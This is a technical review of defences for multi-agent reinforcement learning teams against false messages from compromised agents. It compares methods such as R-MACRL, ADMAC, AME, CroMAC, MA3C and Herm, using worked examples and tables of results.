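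The battle with the 55% result looks like a hard case for repair. Only the scout, an Overseer, knows where the enemy is, and it has to tell two fighting units. If its message is false, no other agent's message contains the true position. But the compromised agent was chosen at random, so it was not always the scout, and the attack may have left some of the scout's honest message for the reconstructor to use.

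The filter also coped with two attackers in a team of four, although it took much longer to train. The two attackers could not coordinate their lies.

### Does repair work better than removal?

Xue and colleagues tested the filter's detector and reconstructor by randomizing one at a time. When they replaced the reconstructor with a generator of random messages, the agents barely recovered from the attack. The filter also did poorly when it rebuilt a randomly chosen agent's message instead of the one the detector picked.

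These results show that the detector has to find the right message and that reconstructing it works better than replacing it with noise. They don't show that reconstructing a message is better than deleting it, because a random message can be worse than none. A fairer test would have compared reconstruction with removing flagged messages or replacing them with an average honest message.

In the search task, removal would work as well as repair. Without the false coordinate, the fifth drone would average the other three and still fly to within a cell of the beacon. Repair is clearly better than removal only when no other message contains the same information, which is also when repair is hardest.

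### Training against many attackers

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker learn again. The CommNet team's return fell by about 30% in the task without a penalty and 20% in the task with one. The return also fell with NDQ. These results fit Rudzītis and Chiumento's description of the filter as trained to reverse specific manipulations that its designer anticipated.

The response from Xue and colleagues was R-MACRL, which trains many attackers and many filters against each other. It treats the contest as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The procedure is:

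1. Start with a few attackers and a few filters. Play every attacker against every filter and put the average team returns in a table.
2. Solve the table for the best random mixture of filters and the best random mixture of attackers. At this solution, called a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its mixture.
3. Train a new attacker against the mixture of filters, and a new filter against the mixture of attackers.
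4. Add both to the table and repeat, until the new ones are no improvement or the training budget runs out.

A small example shows why a mixture helps. The numbers are team returns.

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 40 | 20 |
| Filter B | 25 | 35 |

The attacker can hold the team to 20 if the team always uses filter A, and to 25 if it always uses filter B. If the team picks at random, using A one third of the time and B two thirds, it averages 30 against either attacker (40/3 + 2 × 25/3 = 30 and 20/3 + 2 × 35/3 = 30). Even an attacker that knows these proportions cannot know which filter the team will use next.

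The measured gains were small. Xue and colleagues compared R-MACRL with a single filter trained in the ordinary way.

| Team return under attack | Single filter | R-MACRL | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 40.74 | 41.75 | 2% |
| CommNet, penalty | 31.91 | 35.38 | 11% |
| TarMAC, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 | 4% |
| TarMAC, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 | 5% |
| NDQ, first battle | 11.32 | 12.36 | 9% |
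| NDQ, scout battle | 16.33 | 17.70 | 8% |

R-MACRL did better in every row, by 2% to 11%. With two attackers in the four-agent StarCraft teams, it improved the return by 2% in one battle and 8% in the other.

It is hard to tell how much of the retrained attackers' damage R-MACRL prevented. Xue and colleagues stopped training the first CommNet attackers when the teams' returns fell to 23 and 20, which implies that the teams earned roughly 38 and 30 before any attack. Even under attack, the returns in the table are higher than 38 and 30, so they were probably measured differently.

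Xue and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished mixture of filters, a test that the single filter had failed. A team at the true equilibrium would have the best worst-case return that any mixture of filters can achieve, but the trained mixture covers only the attacks found during training.

### Giving each message a separate effect on the decision

The filter in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses what the receiver already knows. In the paper's example, an agent is told that the target is at (1, 1) but has already searched there and found nothing, so it should be able to work out that the message is false.

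Yu and colleagues' method, ADMAC, gives each message a confidence weight between 0 and 1 instead of classifying it as true or false. They argue that a useful message contains something the receiver does not know, so the receiver can rarely be certain whether it is true. They also argue that any cut-off between trusting and ignoring messages would be hard to choose.

Mitchell and colleagues had already weighted messages in 2020, but their weighted messages then passed together through further layers of a neural network. Halving a weight in such a network does not necessarily halve the message's effect on the action. ADMAC keeps the effects separate until the last step:

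v = base(h) + Σⱼ wⱼ × effect(o, mⱼ)

P(action k) = exp(v[k]) / Σₗ exp(v[l])

Here *o* is the receiver's current observation and *h* is its memory of its observations so far. The vectors v, base and effect each contain one number per available action. The base vector scores the actions without any messages, and effect(o, mⱼ) is what the message from sender *j* adds to or subtracts from each score. The weight wⱼ comes from a separate network, the reliability estimator, which takes h, o and mⱼ as inputs. The last line turns the total scores into probabilities.

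Yu and colleagues proved that the weight works in the intended direction. If a message favours one action over all others, raising its weight always raises the probability of that action. To see why, let *aⱼ* be the score of action *j* from everything except this message, and *bⱼ* the score that the message adds at full weight. The probability of action *k* can then be written as

P(k) = 1 / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ − aₖ) × exp(w(bⱼ − bₖ)).

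If *k* is the action that the message supports most, bⱼ − bₖ is negative for every other action *j* (or zero in a tie). Increasing *w* therefore shrinks the terms in the sum and raises P(k). Similarly, increasing *w* lowers the probability of the action that the message supports least. The probabilities of the actions in between can rise or fall.

### A choice between three actions

Suppose a drone can fly north, fly east or hover. It has received one honest message that supports flying north and one false message that strongly supports flying east.

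| Score | North | East | Hover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Honest message | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 |
| False message | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Total, false message at weight 1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Total, false message at weight 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

With both weights at 1, the drone flies east with probability 75% and north with probability 18%. If the estimator lowers the false message's weight to 0.2, the probability of flying north rises to 65% and the probability of flying east falls to 24%. North becomes more likely than east when the weight w drops below about 0.53, where 1.8 − w equals 0.2 + 2w.

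A false message with a weight of 0.2 has some influence, and the drone still flies east almost a quarter of the time. But partial weights make the estimator's mistakes less severe, since an honest message that wrongly gets a weight of 0.7 can still change the decision.

Keeping the effects of messages separate prevents an agent from properly combining messages that make sense only together. One teammate may report that the beacon is behind a door, and another that the door is open. Neither report should change the drone's route much on its own, but together they should. ADMAC just adds their scores. Its published formula also updates the memory from observations only, so an agent forgets each message after the step in which it arrives and doesn't remember which teammates have misled it.

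### What counts as a reliable message

To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues needed examples of reliable and unreliable messages. They did not simply label tampered messages as unreliable, because tampering can be harmless. Their rule depends on the decision:

- The best action is the one the receiver would most probably choose if nobody had tampered with any messages.
- A message is reliable if it scores the best action above the average of its scores for all actions. Otherwise it is unreliable.

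Suppose that flying north is the best action in the example. The honest message gives it 0.8, above that message's average of 0.2, so the message counts as reliable. The false message gives it −1.0, below its average of 0.33, so it counts as unreliable. Under this rule, a tampered message still counts as reliable if it rates the best action above its average, and an honest message counts as unreliable if it does not.

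The rule assumes that the team's normal decisions are good. It can also fail when a message gives the best action an above-average score but gives another action a higher one. Suppose the false message adds 0.3 to north, 2.0 to east and −3.0 to hovering. North's score is above the average of −0.23, so the rule labels the message reliable. At full weight, the message brings the totals to 2.1 for north and 2.2 for east, and flying east becomes the drone's most likely action. Even an estimator that reproduced every label would let this message through. Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker that looks for such messages, and the policy network may not allow all of them.

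ADMAC's training has three stages:

1. The team learns to act and communicate without any attacks and with every weight set to 1.
2. The finished team plays more episodes while the researchers replace many of its messages with false ones. Some are random, and others are honest messages shifted in the direction that most reduces the probability of the best action. The agents calculate what they would do with the false messages, but carry out the actions they would normally have taken. Each message gets a label under the rule above.
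3. The estimator learns to predict the labels from the receiver's memory, its observation and the message.

The policy is frozen after the first stage, so later training on attacks cannot make it worse at cooperating. But if the estimator gives honest messages too little weight, the agents can still perform worse when there is no attack.

### Tests with unfamiliar attacks

Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three tasks, each with five agents:

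- In Food Collector, each agent looks for its own food item and announces the coordinates of any item that belongs to someone else.
- In Predator Prey, agents that can see only one cell around them search a 10-by-10 grid for prey that stays still.
- In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but cannot collect it, and has to guide a teammate there.

Messages in Food Collector have a fixed format, while agents in the other two tasks learn how to encode their messages. The score is the number of steps the team needs, so lower is better.

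The attacker altered each message with a fixed probability of up to 30%, using one of four methods that were absent from the estimator's training. One added random noise. Another generated ten random messages and sent the most harmful. The other two calculated which changes would most reduce the probability of the best action; one made them in a single large step and the other in five smaller ones.

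ADMAC performed best overall. Training the whole team under attack, a common alternative, helped against strong attacks but made the team slightly slower when there was no attack. AME, a method by Sun and colleagues that acts on what most messages agree on, also gave some protection but performed poorly without an attack.

The tests were probably easier for ADMAC because the calculated attacks, though new in form, had the same aim as the attacks in its training data and also followed the policy's gradient. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether the attacker took the reliability estimator into account. If it did not, the attacks were not fully adaptive, and an attacker that also tried to keep its weight high might do more damage.

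The tampering also affected messages at random, so most of the messages a receiver got at any step were probably unaltered. Xue and colleagues instead tested a sender that always sent false messages.

Yu and colleagues also tested how much each part of the method contributed. With all weights fixed at 1, the separate-effects policy performed no worse than TarMAC when there was no attack and was sometimes slightly more robust under attack. Adding the estimator provided most of the protection, especially against calculated attacks. A hypothetical estimator that always gave the correct label did better still, so the real estimator's mistakes cause at least part of the remaining damage.

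These mistakes were most common in Treasure Hunt, the task in which communication mattered most. The estimator's recall, the share of the cases it should have picked out that it did, was 0.79 there, compared with 0.90 in Food Collector and 0.87 in Predator Prey. Its precision was 0.76, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 in the other two.

### When only the sender knows

Treasure Hunt is difficult because only one agent knows where each treasure is. Yu and colleagues argue that the same difficulty makes repairing messages not very practical, because a useful message has to tell the receiver something new and an attacker may replace it entirely. They did not test this argument on Xue and colleagues' filter.

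The argument holds when an attacker replaces a message outright and no other agent has the information, but it is too strong as a general objection because there are two ways to recover a message. The first is to use what remains of the original, as the filter from 2022 could. This is easiest when a team uses a small set of valid messages and the attacker changes one only slightly, because the receiver can then pick the nearest valid message. This kind of repair helps only when the attacker alters an existing message, which Standen and colleagues distinguish from injecting a new one.

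The second way is to use other evidence, such as other agents' reports and recent events. *Communication-efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Spatiotemporal Information Hub*, by Ding, Lyu and colleagues, uses this evidence to fill in lost messages. In their 2026 method, MATCH, agents send their observations to a central hub. The hub merges different agents' views of the same object, adds its reconstructions of recent steps, and estimates the full state of the environment. It learns to do this in training by comparing its estimates with the true state.

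In two StarCraft battles, MATCH's win rate stayed nearly the same under light, medium and heavy message loss. In one of them, only the scout can find the enemy. When one of the scout's messages is lost, the hub can probably estimate the enemy's position from messages that arrived a few steps earlier.

This wouldn't work if the scout were compromised, because the hub would receive a false position at every step and its record of earlier steps would be false too. A false message also has to be detected before it can be repaired, whereas a lost one leaves an obvious gap. MATCH has no check for false reports and would merge them with the true ones.

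Detecting false messages accurately doesn't always help much. Rudzītis and Chiumento's drone filter detected them almost perfectly, but replacing them improved the formation only slightly on average, and by 33.6% at best.

Down-weighting avoids guessing the original message, but the receiver still has to judge whether the message is true. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to contain information that no other agent has, so their argument against repair also applies to their own method. A receiver that knows nothing about a distant treasure can't tell whether the treasure's reported position is correct, and ADMAC does not compare the report with messages from other agents.

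The estimator may have done as well as it did in Treasure Hunt because many of the false messages looked unusual. Random vectors and messages pushed far along a gradient may not resemble anything an honest teammate would send. A harder test would use an honest message from a different episode, which looks normal but gives the wrong position.

If a message gives no clue about whether it is reliable, the estimator can only use how common reliable messages were in its training data. Yu and colleagues say in one place that they replaced two thirds of the messages and in another that they replaced half. If half of the hard-to-check messages in the training data were labeled "reliable", the estimator would give every such message a weight of about 0.5, even in a team where 95% of messages are honest.

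Suppose that, in the three-action example, the surprising message was true and the drone should fly east. The message needs a weight above 0.53 to change the drone's preferred action, so at 0.5 the drone would ignore a correct warning. The designer could train the estimator on a more realistic mixture, but then all hard-to-check messages, including the false ones, would get a weight of about 0.95. Without more evidence, no weight can protect the team from false messages of this kind and still let it use the true ones.

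### A later test of R-MACRL

*Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested R-MACRL with two other communication methods, T2MAC and I2C, in which agents learn which teammates are worth communicating with. The teams had seven to ten agents, and the attacker learned to send messages that minimised the team's reward.

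| Win rate (%) | No attack, no filter | No attack, R-MACRL | Attack, no filter | Attack, R-MACRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, StarCraft | 81.2 | 80.9 | 27.8 | 33.2 |
| T2MAC, navigation | 87.4 | 84.9 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| T2MAC, traffic | 91.7 | 90.8 | 45.8 | 47.4 |
| T2MAC, pursuit | 88.6 | 88.0 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| I2C, StarCraft | 76.9 | 76.1 | 22.4 | 29.6 |
| I2C, navigation | 80.1 | 79.8 | 24.3 | 30.1 |
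| I2C, traffic | 85.2 | 86.2 | 37.7 | 40.2 |
| I2C, pursuit | 82.4 | 82.9 | 32.5 | 35.9 |

R-MACRL raised the win rate under attack in every case, but by less than ten percentage points. It recovered 1% to 17% of the performance lost to the attack, far less than the nearly three quarters that the original filter recovered with TarMAC against a fixed attacker. When the attacker sent random messages instead, the gains were 1.1 to 8.6 points. AME did somewhat better than R-MACRL in every attack test.

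The filter also lowered no-attack performance in six of the eight cases, by at most 2.5 points. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the filter sometimes altering correct messages. Training the reconstructor to return honest messages unchanged evidently did not prevent this.

These results are the best outside evidence on R-MACRL, but the researchers who produced them were presenting a competing method and had less reason to tune the older ones. They did not test ADMAC. Song and colleagues describe ADMAC in their October 2026 paper but compare their own method with other defences, so the evidence for ADMAC still comes mainly from its designers.

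Ma and colleagues' own method, DMAC, makes the team less dependent on any one message, without using a filter. They noticed that teams often rely on a few links between agents. With T2MAC, 30% of the links carried nearly 70% of the communication. DMAC trains an adversary to find the links whose loss hurts the team most and to cut as few of them as possible. The team then retrains with those links cut and learns to get its information in other ways.

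Teams trained this way won 58% to 70% of their games under the learned attack, compared with 30% to 47% for R-MACRL. They also won slightly more often than the original teams when there was no attack. The adversary had only blocked messages during training, so the teams had not practised against false ones. A team that can get the same information from several members is harmed less when one of them sends a false message. DMAC cannot create alternative sources where none exist, as in the StarCraft battle where only the scout can find the enemy.

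## Acting on what most messages agree on

A receiver that gets messages about the same thing from several teammates can act on what most of those messages support, without having to work out which teammate is lying.

In the search task, the fifth drone missed the beacon because it averaged the four coordinates. It would have found the beacon if it had used the median, or middle value. The x values 19, 20, 21 and 100 have a median of 20.5, halfway between the two middle ones. The subtler lie of 44 gives the same median, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the largest value is. Whatever the fourth sender reports, it can only move the target's x value between 19.5 and 20.5.

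This protection ends abruptly once half the messages are false. If the four values are 20, 21, 100 and 100, the median is 60.5.

Taking the median of messages makes sense only when their numbers have a fixed meaning, as coordinates do. In a code that agents have invented, the median of each number may mean nothing. The Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids this problem by comparing the actions that messages lead to instead of the messages themselves. The final version was published in 2023 as *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication*.

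### Voting over subsets of messages

AME works as follows:

1. During training, the agent sees only *k* of its incoming messages at each step, chosen at random, and learns to act on those.
2. In deployment, the agent runs this subset policy on every possible set of *k* messages. Each set produces one proposed action.
3. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, it takes the one with the most votes. If its action consists of continuous numbers, it takes the median of each number.

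The training needs no labels or false messages. Sun and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the messages a receiver gets are false, but they let the attacker change those messages in any way, including making them support each other.

An honest majority of messages is not enough by itself, because one false message contaminates every subset that includes it. Suppose an agent receives eight messages, two of them false. Then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are clean, meaning they contain only honest messages, but only 20 of the 56 possible sets of three are clean. The table gives the number of clean subsets for other cases.

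| Subset size *k* | All subsets | Clean, 1 false message | Clean, 2 false messages | Clean, 3 false messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 28 | 21 | 15 | 10 |
| 3 | 56 | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 15 | 5 |

An agent that receives eight messages can use subsets of up to three if one message is false, two if two are false and one if three are false, and most subsets will still contain no false messages. Guarding against more false messages therefore requires smaller subsets, which give the policy less information for each decision. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest subset size *k* that still leaves most subsets free of false messages.

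### What the certificate promises

AME comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that holds for every attack within its assumptions. Let *n* be the number of messages the agent receives, *C* the largest number that may be false, and (n choose k) the number of ways to pick *k* messages from *n*.

For continuous actions, the condition is that clean subsets outnumber all the others:

(n − C choose k) > ½ × (n choose k).

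If more than half the subsets are clean, every number in the final action lies between the lowest and highest values that clean subsets proposed for it, because the median of a mostly clean list cannot be above all the clean values or below all of them. The designer can check this condition before deployment. Subsets of one message (*k* = 1) satisfy it whenever fewer than half the messages are false.

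For a list of actions, the winner must get more votes than there are contaminated subsets:

votes for the winner > (n choose k) − (n − C choose k).

With eight messages, two of them false, and subsets of two, the right-hand side is 28 − 15 = 13. If an action gets 14 votes, at least one must come from a pair of honest messages, so the theorem guarantees that the agent takes an action some honest messages support. The designer cannot be sure in advance that any action will reach 14 votes, because that depends on how well the honest messages agree, but the agent can count the votes at each step to check whether the guarantee holds.

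Requiring only one clean vote is a low standard. Suppose 13 clean pairs favour flying north and two favour east. If the attacker gets all 13 contaminated pairs to favour east, east wins by 15 votes to 13. This result satisfies the theorem, even though most clean pairs favoured north.

The guarantee about reward has the same weakness. If the conditions hold at every step, the agent's total reward under attack is at least as high as the lowest total the subset policy could get without an attack. That lowest total comes from a run in which the random subsets produce the worst action every time.

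Sun and colleagues suggest estimating this figure by running the subset policy during training, but an estimate from ordinary runs would probably be too high. In the example, a random clean pair favours east with probability 2/15, so ten such choices in a row would occur by chance in only about two of every billion runs, whereas an attacker could produce them every time.

For continuous actions, the guaranteed range can also include bad actions. Suppose a craft has three thrusters, and three subsets each propose firing a different one: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each number is 0, so the craft fires none of them, even though every subset proposed firing one. In the example Sun and colleagues give, the intermediate action is safe, because a car can drive at 45 miles per hour when honest messages support 40 or 50.

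The reward guarantee for continuous actions is weaker still. It limits the loss in expected reward to

(ε₁ + γ × V × ε₂) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and V is the largest size that expected total reward can have. The other two terms compare actions within the guaranteed range: ε₁ is the largest difference in immediate reward, and ε₂, which lies between 0 and 2, measures how much the probabilities of the next state can differ. With γ = 0.99, V = 100, ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.01, the limit is 99, so the formula allows almost all the reward to disappear. If the environment is deterministic and slightly different actions lead to slightly different states, ε₂ is 2 and the formula guarantees nothing. The useful guarantee for continuous tasks is the one about the range of actions.

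### Tests against attackers that learn

Sun and colleagues tested AME on two main tasks. In the first, a version of Food Collector, nine agents searched for food of their own colour, avoided poison and told each other about food they had seen. In the second, ten distributors each stocked three products for a shared population of 300 buyers, and reported the demand they had observed so that all of them could estimate it better.

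The simple attackers sent random extreme values in Food Collector. In the stock task, they shuffled the demand figures or reported popular products as unpopular. The adaptive attacker used reinforcement learning to minimise the reward of one chosen victim.

AME used pairs of messages. In both tasks, most pairs contain no false message when two of the messages are false. With one or two attackers, the victim earned about as much reward as with none, even when the attackers had learned their attacks. With three, which is more than the certificate covers, AME still did better than the alternatives. An unprotected agent lost much of its reward and sometimes did worse than an agent that received no messages.

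Adversarial training, in which the agent and an attacker take turns learning, made the agent no more robust than it was with no defence. Sun and colleagues suspect that this training works poorly when any of several messages may be false and the false messages can differ greatly from the originals.

These are good results against an attacker that had ample opportunity to learn from the victim's losses, although a more informed attacker could also calculate which votes it needed to change. However, both tasks suited AME because agents could affect each other only through messages, and many agents had similar information to share. The tests also measured one victim's reward, not how a whole team performed when the attacker misled several members at once.

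Another result suggests that voting only partly explains why AME works. To save computation, an agent can run the policy on a random sample of subsets instead of all of them. The guarantee then holds only with some probability at each step. If two of eight messages are false and the agent samples five pairs, there is a 57% chance that most of those pairs contain no false message.

In the most extreme case, Sun and colleagues used a single random pair of messages, so there was no vote. Almost half the possible pairs contained a false message, but the agent still earned much more reward under attack than an unprotected one, though less than with the full vote. Some of the protection therefore comes from reading fewer messages, or from training that stops the policy from depending on any particular message.

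In a third task, nine agents moved small windows over an image of a handwritten digit and shared what they saw in a learned code. AME protected them against learned attackers and still performed well when six of the eight messages each agent received were random, which left only one of the 28 possible pairs without a random message. The random messages probably did little harm because they rarely all point to the same wrong action, whereas six coordinated attackers could have controlled the vote.

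### Why voting discards what only one agent knows

A vote cannot distinguish a single misleading message from a single honest message containing information the others lack. With eight messages and one vote per pair, each message affects seven of the 28 votes. If only one agent has seen the food and it reports this honestly, at most seven votes can reflect what it saw. Seven votes might win if the other 21 were spread over many actions, but the certificate requires 14.

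Choosing a different subset size does not solve this. One honest message appears in as many subsets as one liar could contaminate. A certified action must have more votes than that, so any rule strict enough to stop one liar also stops one truthful agent whose information nobody else can confirm.

AME's guarantee is also limited in small teams because it requires fewer than half of an agent's incoming messages to be misleading. In the StarCraft battle with one scout and two fighting units, each agent receives only two messages, so the guarantee does not cover even one misleading message. With three incoming messages it covers one, but only if the subset policy uses a single message at a time.

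In Hallway, another standard test, each agent knows only its own position in a corridor, and all of them must reach the goal at the same moment, so each agent needs to know where every teammate is. Song and colleagues added AME to an existing communication method and found that, even without an attack, the combination succeeded in only 5.3% of episodes in one version of Hallway and 3.6% in another. They attribute this to the small number of agents and the need for every message. The result is consistent with Yu and colleagues' comparison of AME with ADMAC, in which AME also performed poorly without an attack.

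AME can also help identify liars. Sun and colleagues compared the action that each single message led to with the median action. In a test with two hacked agents and six honest ones, the hacked agents' messages led to actions further from the median. Removing a suspected liar lets the designer use larger subsets. With 29 messages, three of them false, the largest size at which most subsets contain no false messages is five; after removing one false message, it is eight. But the same problem arises here, because an honest scout with unique information would also lead the receiver to an unusual action, and removing the scout would make matters worse.

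A team can learn the redundancy that voting needs, for example by training with its most important links cut, as in DMAC. Such a team should lose less performance when it votes, but Ma and colleagues only compared AME with DMAC and did not test the two combined.

### Small changes to every message

AME assumes an attacker can change only a minority of messages, though by any amount. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication via Multi-view Message Certification*, Yuan, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object that in real systems every channel may be disturbed at once. Their method, CroMAC, instead assumes an attacker can change every message, but can move each number in a message by no more than a fixed amount.

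CroMAC treats each message, and the receiver's own history, as a partial view of the true state. For each view, an encoder outputs a mean and a variance, which is larger when the view is less certain. The receiver then combines all the views:

combined mean = Σⱼ (meanⱼ / varianceⱼ) / Σⱼ (1 / varianceⱼ).

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to more certain estimates. It works well when errors are small but offers little protection against large ones. If three messages each give an x coordinate of 20 with variance 1, and a false one gives 100 with variance 0.1, the combined value is about 82.

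CroMAC's protection comes from how it trains the policy. It encodes the true state as a vector and calculates how far each action's value could move if the numbers in that vector changed slightly. It uses interval bound propagation, which passes the lowest and highest possible values of each number through the network, layer by layer. For example, if an action's value is 2*x* − *y*, and *x* and *y* can each change by up to 0.1, the value can change by at most 0.3.

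Suppose that flying north is worth 5.0 and flying east 4.6, and that each value could be off by 0.3. North could then fall to 4.7 while east rose to 4.9, and the drone would choose east by mistake. Training penalises this overlap of 0.2, multiplied by the difference between the original values (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08), until no small change can reverse an important choice. The message encoder also learns to produce, from messages, the same vector that the state encoder produces from the true state.

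This guarantee is less firm than AME's. The bounds apply to changes in the encoded state, and the designers chose the size of those changes by experiment. The messages also only approximate that state. The 2023 preprint understates the possible error when it bounds the combination step, because it subtracts two error terms that it should add.

In the CroMAC paper's tests on Hallway, foraging, traffic junctions and two StarCraft battles, CroMAC did as well as or better than the methods it was compared with. It resisted attacks poorly in the tests that Song and colleagues published in October 2026. In Hallway, its success rate fell from 99.3% to 16.2% when an attacker shifted each number by a tenth of the typical largest value in a message. That shift may have exceeded the limit CroMAC was trained for, in which case its guarantee did not apply.

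### Practising against varied attackers

A team can also become robust by training against attacks on all its channels, but this is difficult because the number of channels grows quickly with team size. Five agents that all message each other have 20 channels, and if each message contains eight numbers, a single attacker would have to choose 160 numbers at every step.

*Communication-robust multi-agent learning by adaptable auxiliary multi-agent adversary generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides this work among several attackers. In its method, MA3C, each attacker sees what one sender sees and alters only that sender's outgoing messages. In the example, each of five attackers would choose 32 numbers. The attackers all aim to minimise the team's reward, so they can learn to combine small changes that would do little harm separately.

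MA3C keeps a population of attacking teams to avoid preparing the communicating team for only one set of attackers. It uses evolutionary learning to select attacking teams that are harmful and different from each other. The communicating team and the attackers take turns training, so the attacks keep changing as the team improves.

R-MACRL also trains many attackers, but uses them to improve a separate filter, whereas MA3C changes the team's own policy and so needs no component to identify false messages. On Hallway, two StarCraft battles, traffic junctions and a new task called Gold Panner, MA3C was at least as robust as the methods it was compared with. According to a summary published by AlphaGalileo, a research news service, the policies also coped with attacks of different sizes and could transfer their robustness to new tasks after a little further training.

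These results are consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that adversarial training failed, because MA3C limits how much each message can change, while the attackers that defeated adversarial training could replace a few messages completely. MA3C also provides no certificate of robustness, so a kind of attack missing from its population of attackers could still succeed.

### Messages that survive noise

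Song and colleagues built a system called Herm that changes the messages themselves, whereas the methods so far change how agents use them. Herm's messages are hyperdimensional symbols, long vectors that represent facts in a fixed code the agents do not have to learn.

The code starts with a random vector for each basic concept, such as "beacon" or "x coordinate". Two long random vectors are almost unrelated. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. For two random vectors with *d* entries, it typically differs from 0 by about 1/√d, which is about 0.06 for 256 entries and 0.18 for 32.

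A drone uses two operations to represent facts with these vectors. Binding combines two vectors into a new one unlike either, for example to represent "x coordinate = 20". Bundling adds vectors, and the sum stays similar to each of them. To describe a beacon at (20, 30), the drone binds each coordinate to its value, bundles the two results and binds the sum to "beacon". It then bundles this with its information about other objects and adds an encoding of its recent actions.

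Values also need a code that gives nearby numbers similar vectors. Herm starts with one random vector for the lowest value and another for the highest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the vector for 20 takes the first fifth of its entries from the highest value's vector and the rest from the lowest value's vector, so it is almost the same as the vector for 21.

A receiver can decode a message by reversing the binding and finding the closest known value, so people can read the messages too. Because each fact is spread over the whole vector, errors in a few entries do little damage. In a foraging task, Song and colleagues measured how well messages preserved the relative similarity of observations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the symbolic code's score fell from 0.878 to 0.615 under the heaviest random noise, while a learned neural code's score fell from 0.862 to 0.440.

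They then attacked the messages using the policy's gradient, which shows how each number in a message affects which action the agent chooses. One attack took a single step, and the other took five smaller ones. The numbers in the column headings give each attack's strength.

| Success rate (%) | No attack | One step, 0.1 | One step, 0.5 | Five steps, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First StarCraft battle** | | | | |
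| CroMAC | 16.3 | 10.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| AME | 48.9 | 44.1 | 15.1 | 36.0 |
| Herm | 67.2 | 58.3 | 18.6 | 33.9 |
| **Second StarCraft battle** | | | | |
| CroMAC | 64.5 | 10.5 | 0.8 | 24.7 |
| AME | 77.8 | 60.8 | 6.2 | 37.5 |
| Herm | 79.0 | 68.5 | 25.1 | 58.5 |
| **Hallway** | | | | |
| CroMAC | 99.3 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| AME | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Herm | 100.0 | 99.0 | 92.7 | 97.5 |

Herm's advantage is very large in Hallway and clear in the second battle. In the first battle, it comes mostly from Herm's higher success rate without attacks. Under the five-step attack in that battle, AME kept 74% of its no-attack success rate and Herm kept 50%. This is a respectable result for AME, since the attacks apparently altered every message, which violates AME's main assumption.

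The five-step attack did less harm than the one-step attack of the same nominal strength, although several steps usually make an attack stronger. This is probably because Song and colleagues limited the total change to a message only in the five-step attack. For a message of 256 numbers, the one-step attack at strength 0.5 could make a total change about eight times as large.

All these attacks distort an honest message, which is the problem Herm's code is designed to solve. They do not test a compromised sender that uses the code correctly. Such a sender could bind "x coordinate" to 100 instead of 20, producing a valid message that places a beacon where there is none. The receiver would decode it accurately and have no more reason to doubt it than any other message. A readable code would make it easier to check the claim against other agents' reports, but Herm does not do this.

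## What the defences cost

A team bears most of a defence's cost even if no one ever sends it a false message. The table compares six defences, where *n* is the number of agents that can see or hear each other and the running cost is per agent per time step.

| Defence | No-attack performance | Running computation | Training and attack data | Extra communication | What an agent must see or know |
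|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action predictors, Kazari and colleagues | Unchanged until an alarm | n − 1 predictions | Up to n(n − 1) predictors; normal episodes only | None, unless observers pool alarms | Teammates' actions |
| Theory of mind, Piazza and Behzadan | Ignores some honest messages | n − 1 runs of the policy and value function | None | Whole observations in readable form | Teammates' actions, policies and verified positions |
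| Gaussian-process filter, Mitchell and colleagues | Loss up 0.1% | 13 explanations for six agents with at most one liar | Encoder, joint prior and a new team; no attacks | A standard deviation with each value | Relative positions |
| Detect and repair, Xue and colleagues | Up to 2.5 points lower win rate (R-MACRL) | One check per message, plus repairs | Trained attackers, labels and original messages | None | Only the messages |
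| ADMAC, Yu and colleagues | Better than TarMAC in Predator Prey | Two small networks per message | About 300,000 labelled samples | None | Its own observations and memory |
| AME, Sun and colleagues | Poor where agents hold exclusive information | 28 policy runs for eight messages in pairs | No extra computation or attacks | None | How many messages may be false |

### Performance when nobody lies

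Action predictors only monitor behaviour, so they don't affect the team's play until one raises an alarm. Filters act on every message, and they harm the team more when they discard more honest information.

The Gaussian-process filter discards very little. In the image test, it raised the team's loss by 0.1% when every agent was honest. In the coverage task, an honest team covered 70.4% of the free cells in 58 steps with the filter on and 71.9% with it off, a difference that could be due to chance.

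Mitchell and colleagues also tried a much simpler defence in the coverage task. Each agent took the median of each number in its neighbours' messages instead of adding the messages up. With this defence, an honest team covered 50.9% of the cells, or 71% of what the undefended team covered. A team that never communicated covered 45.9%, so the median filter, which removed most honest messages along with the false ones, kept only about a fifth of the benefit of communicating.

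This result probably overstates how much a well-designed median filter would hurt performance. The team had learned to use sums of messages, and the researchers appear to have switched to the median without retraining the team. The median also only delayed coverage. By step 345, every honest team, including the silent one, had covered about 98% of the free cells.

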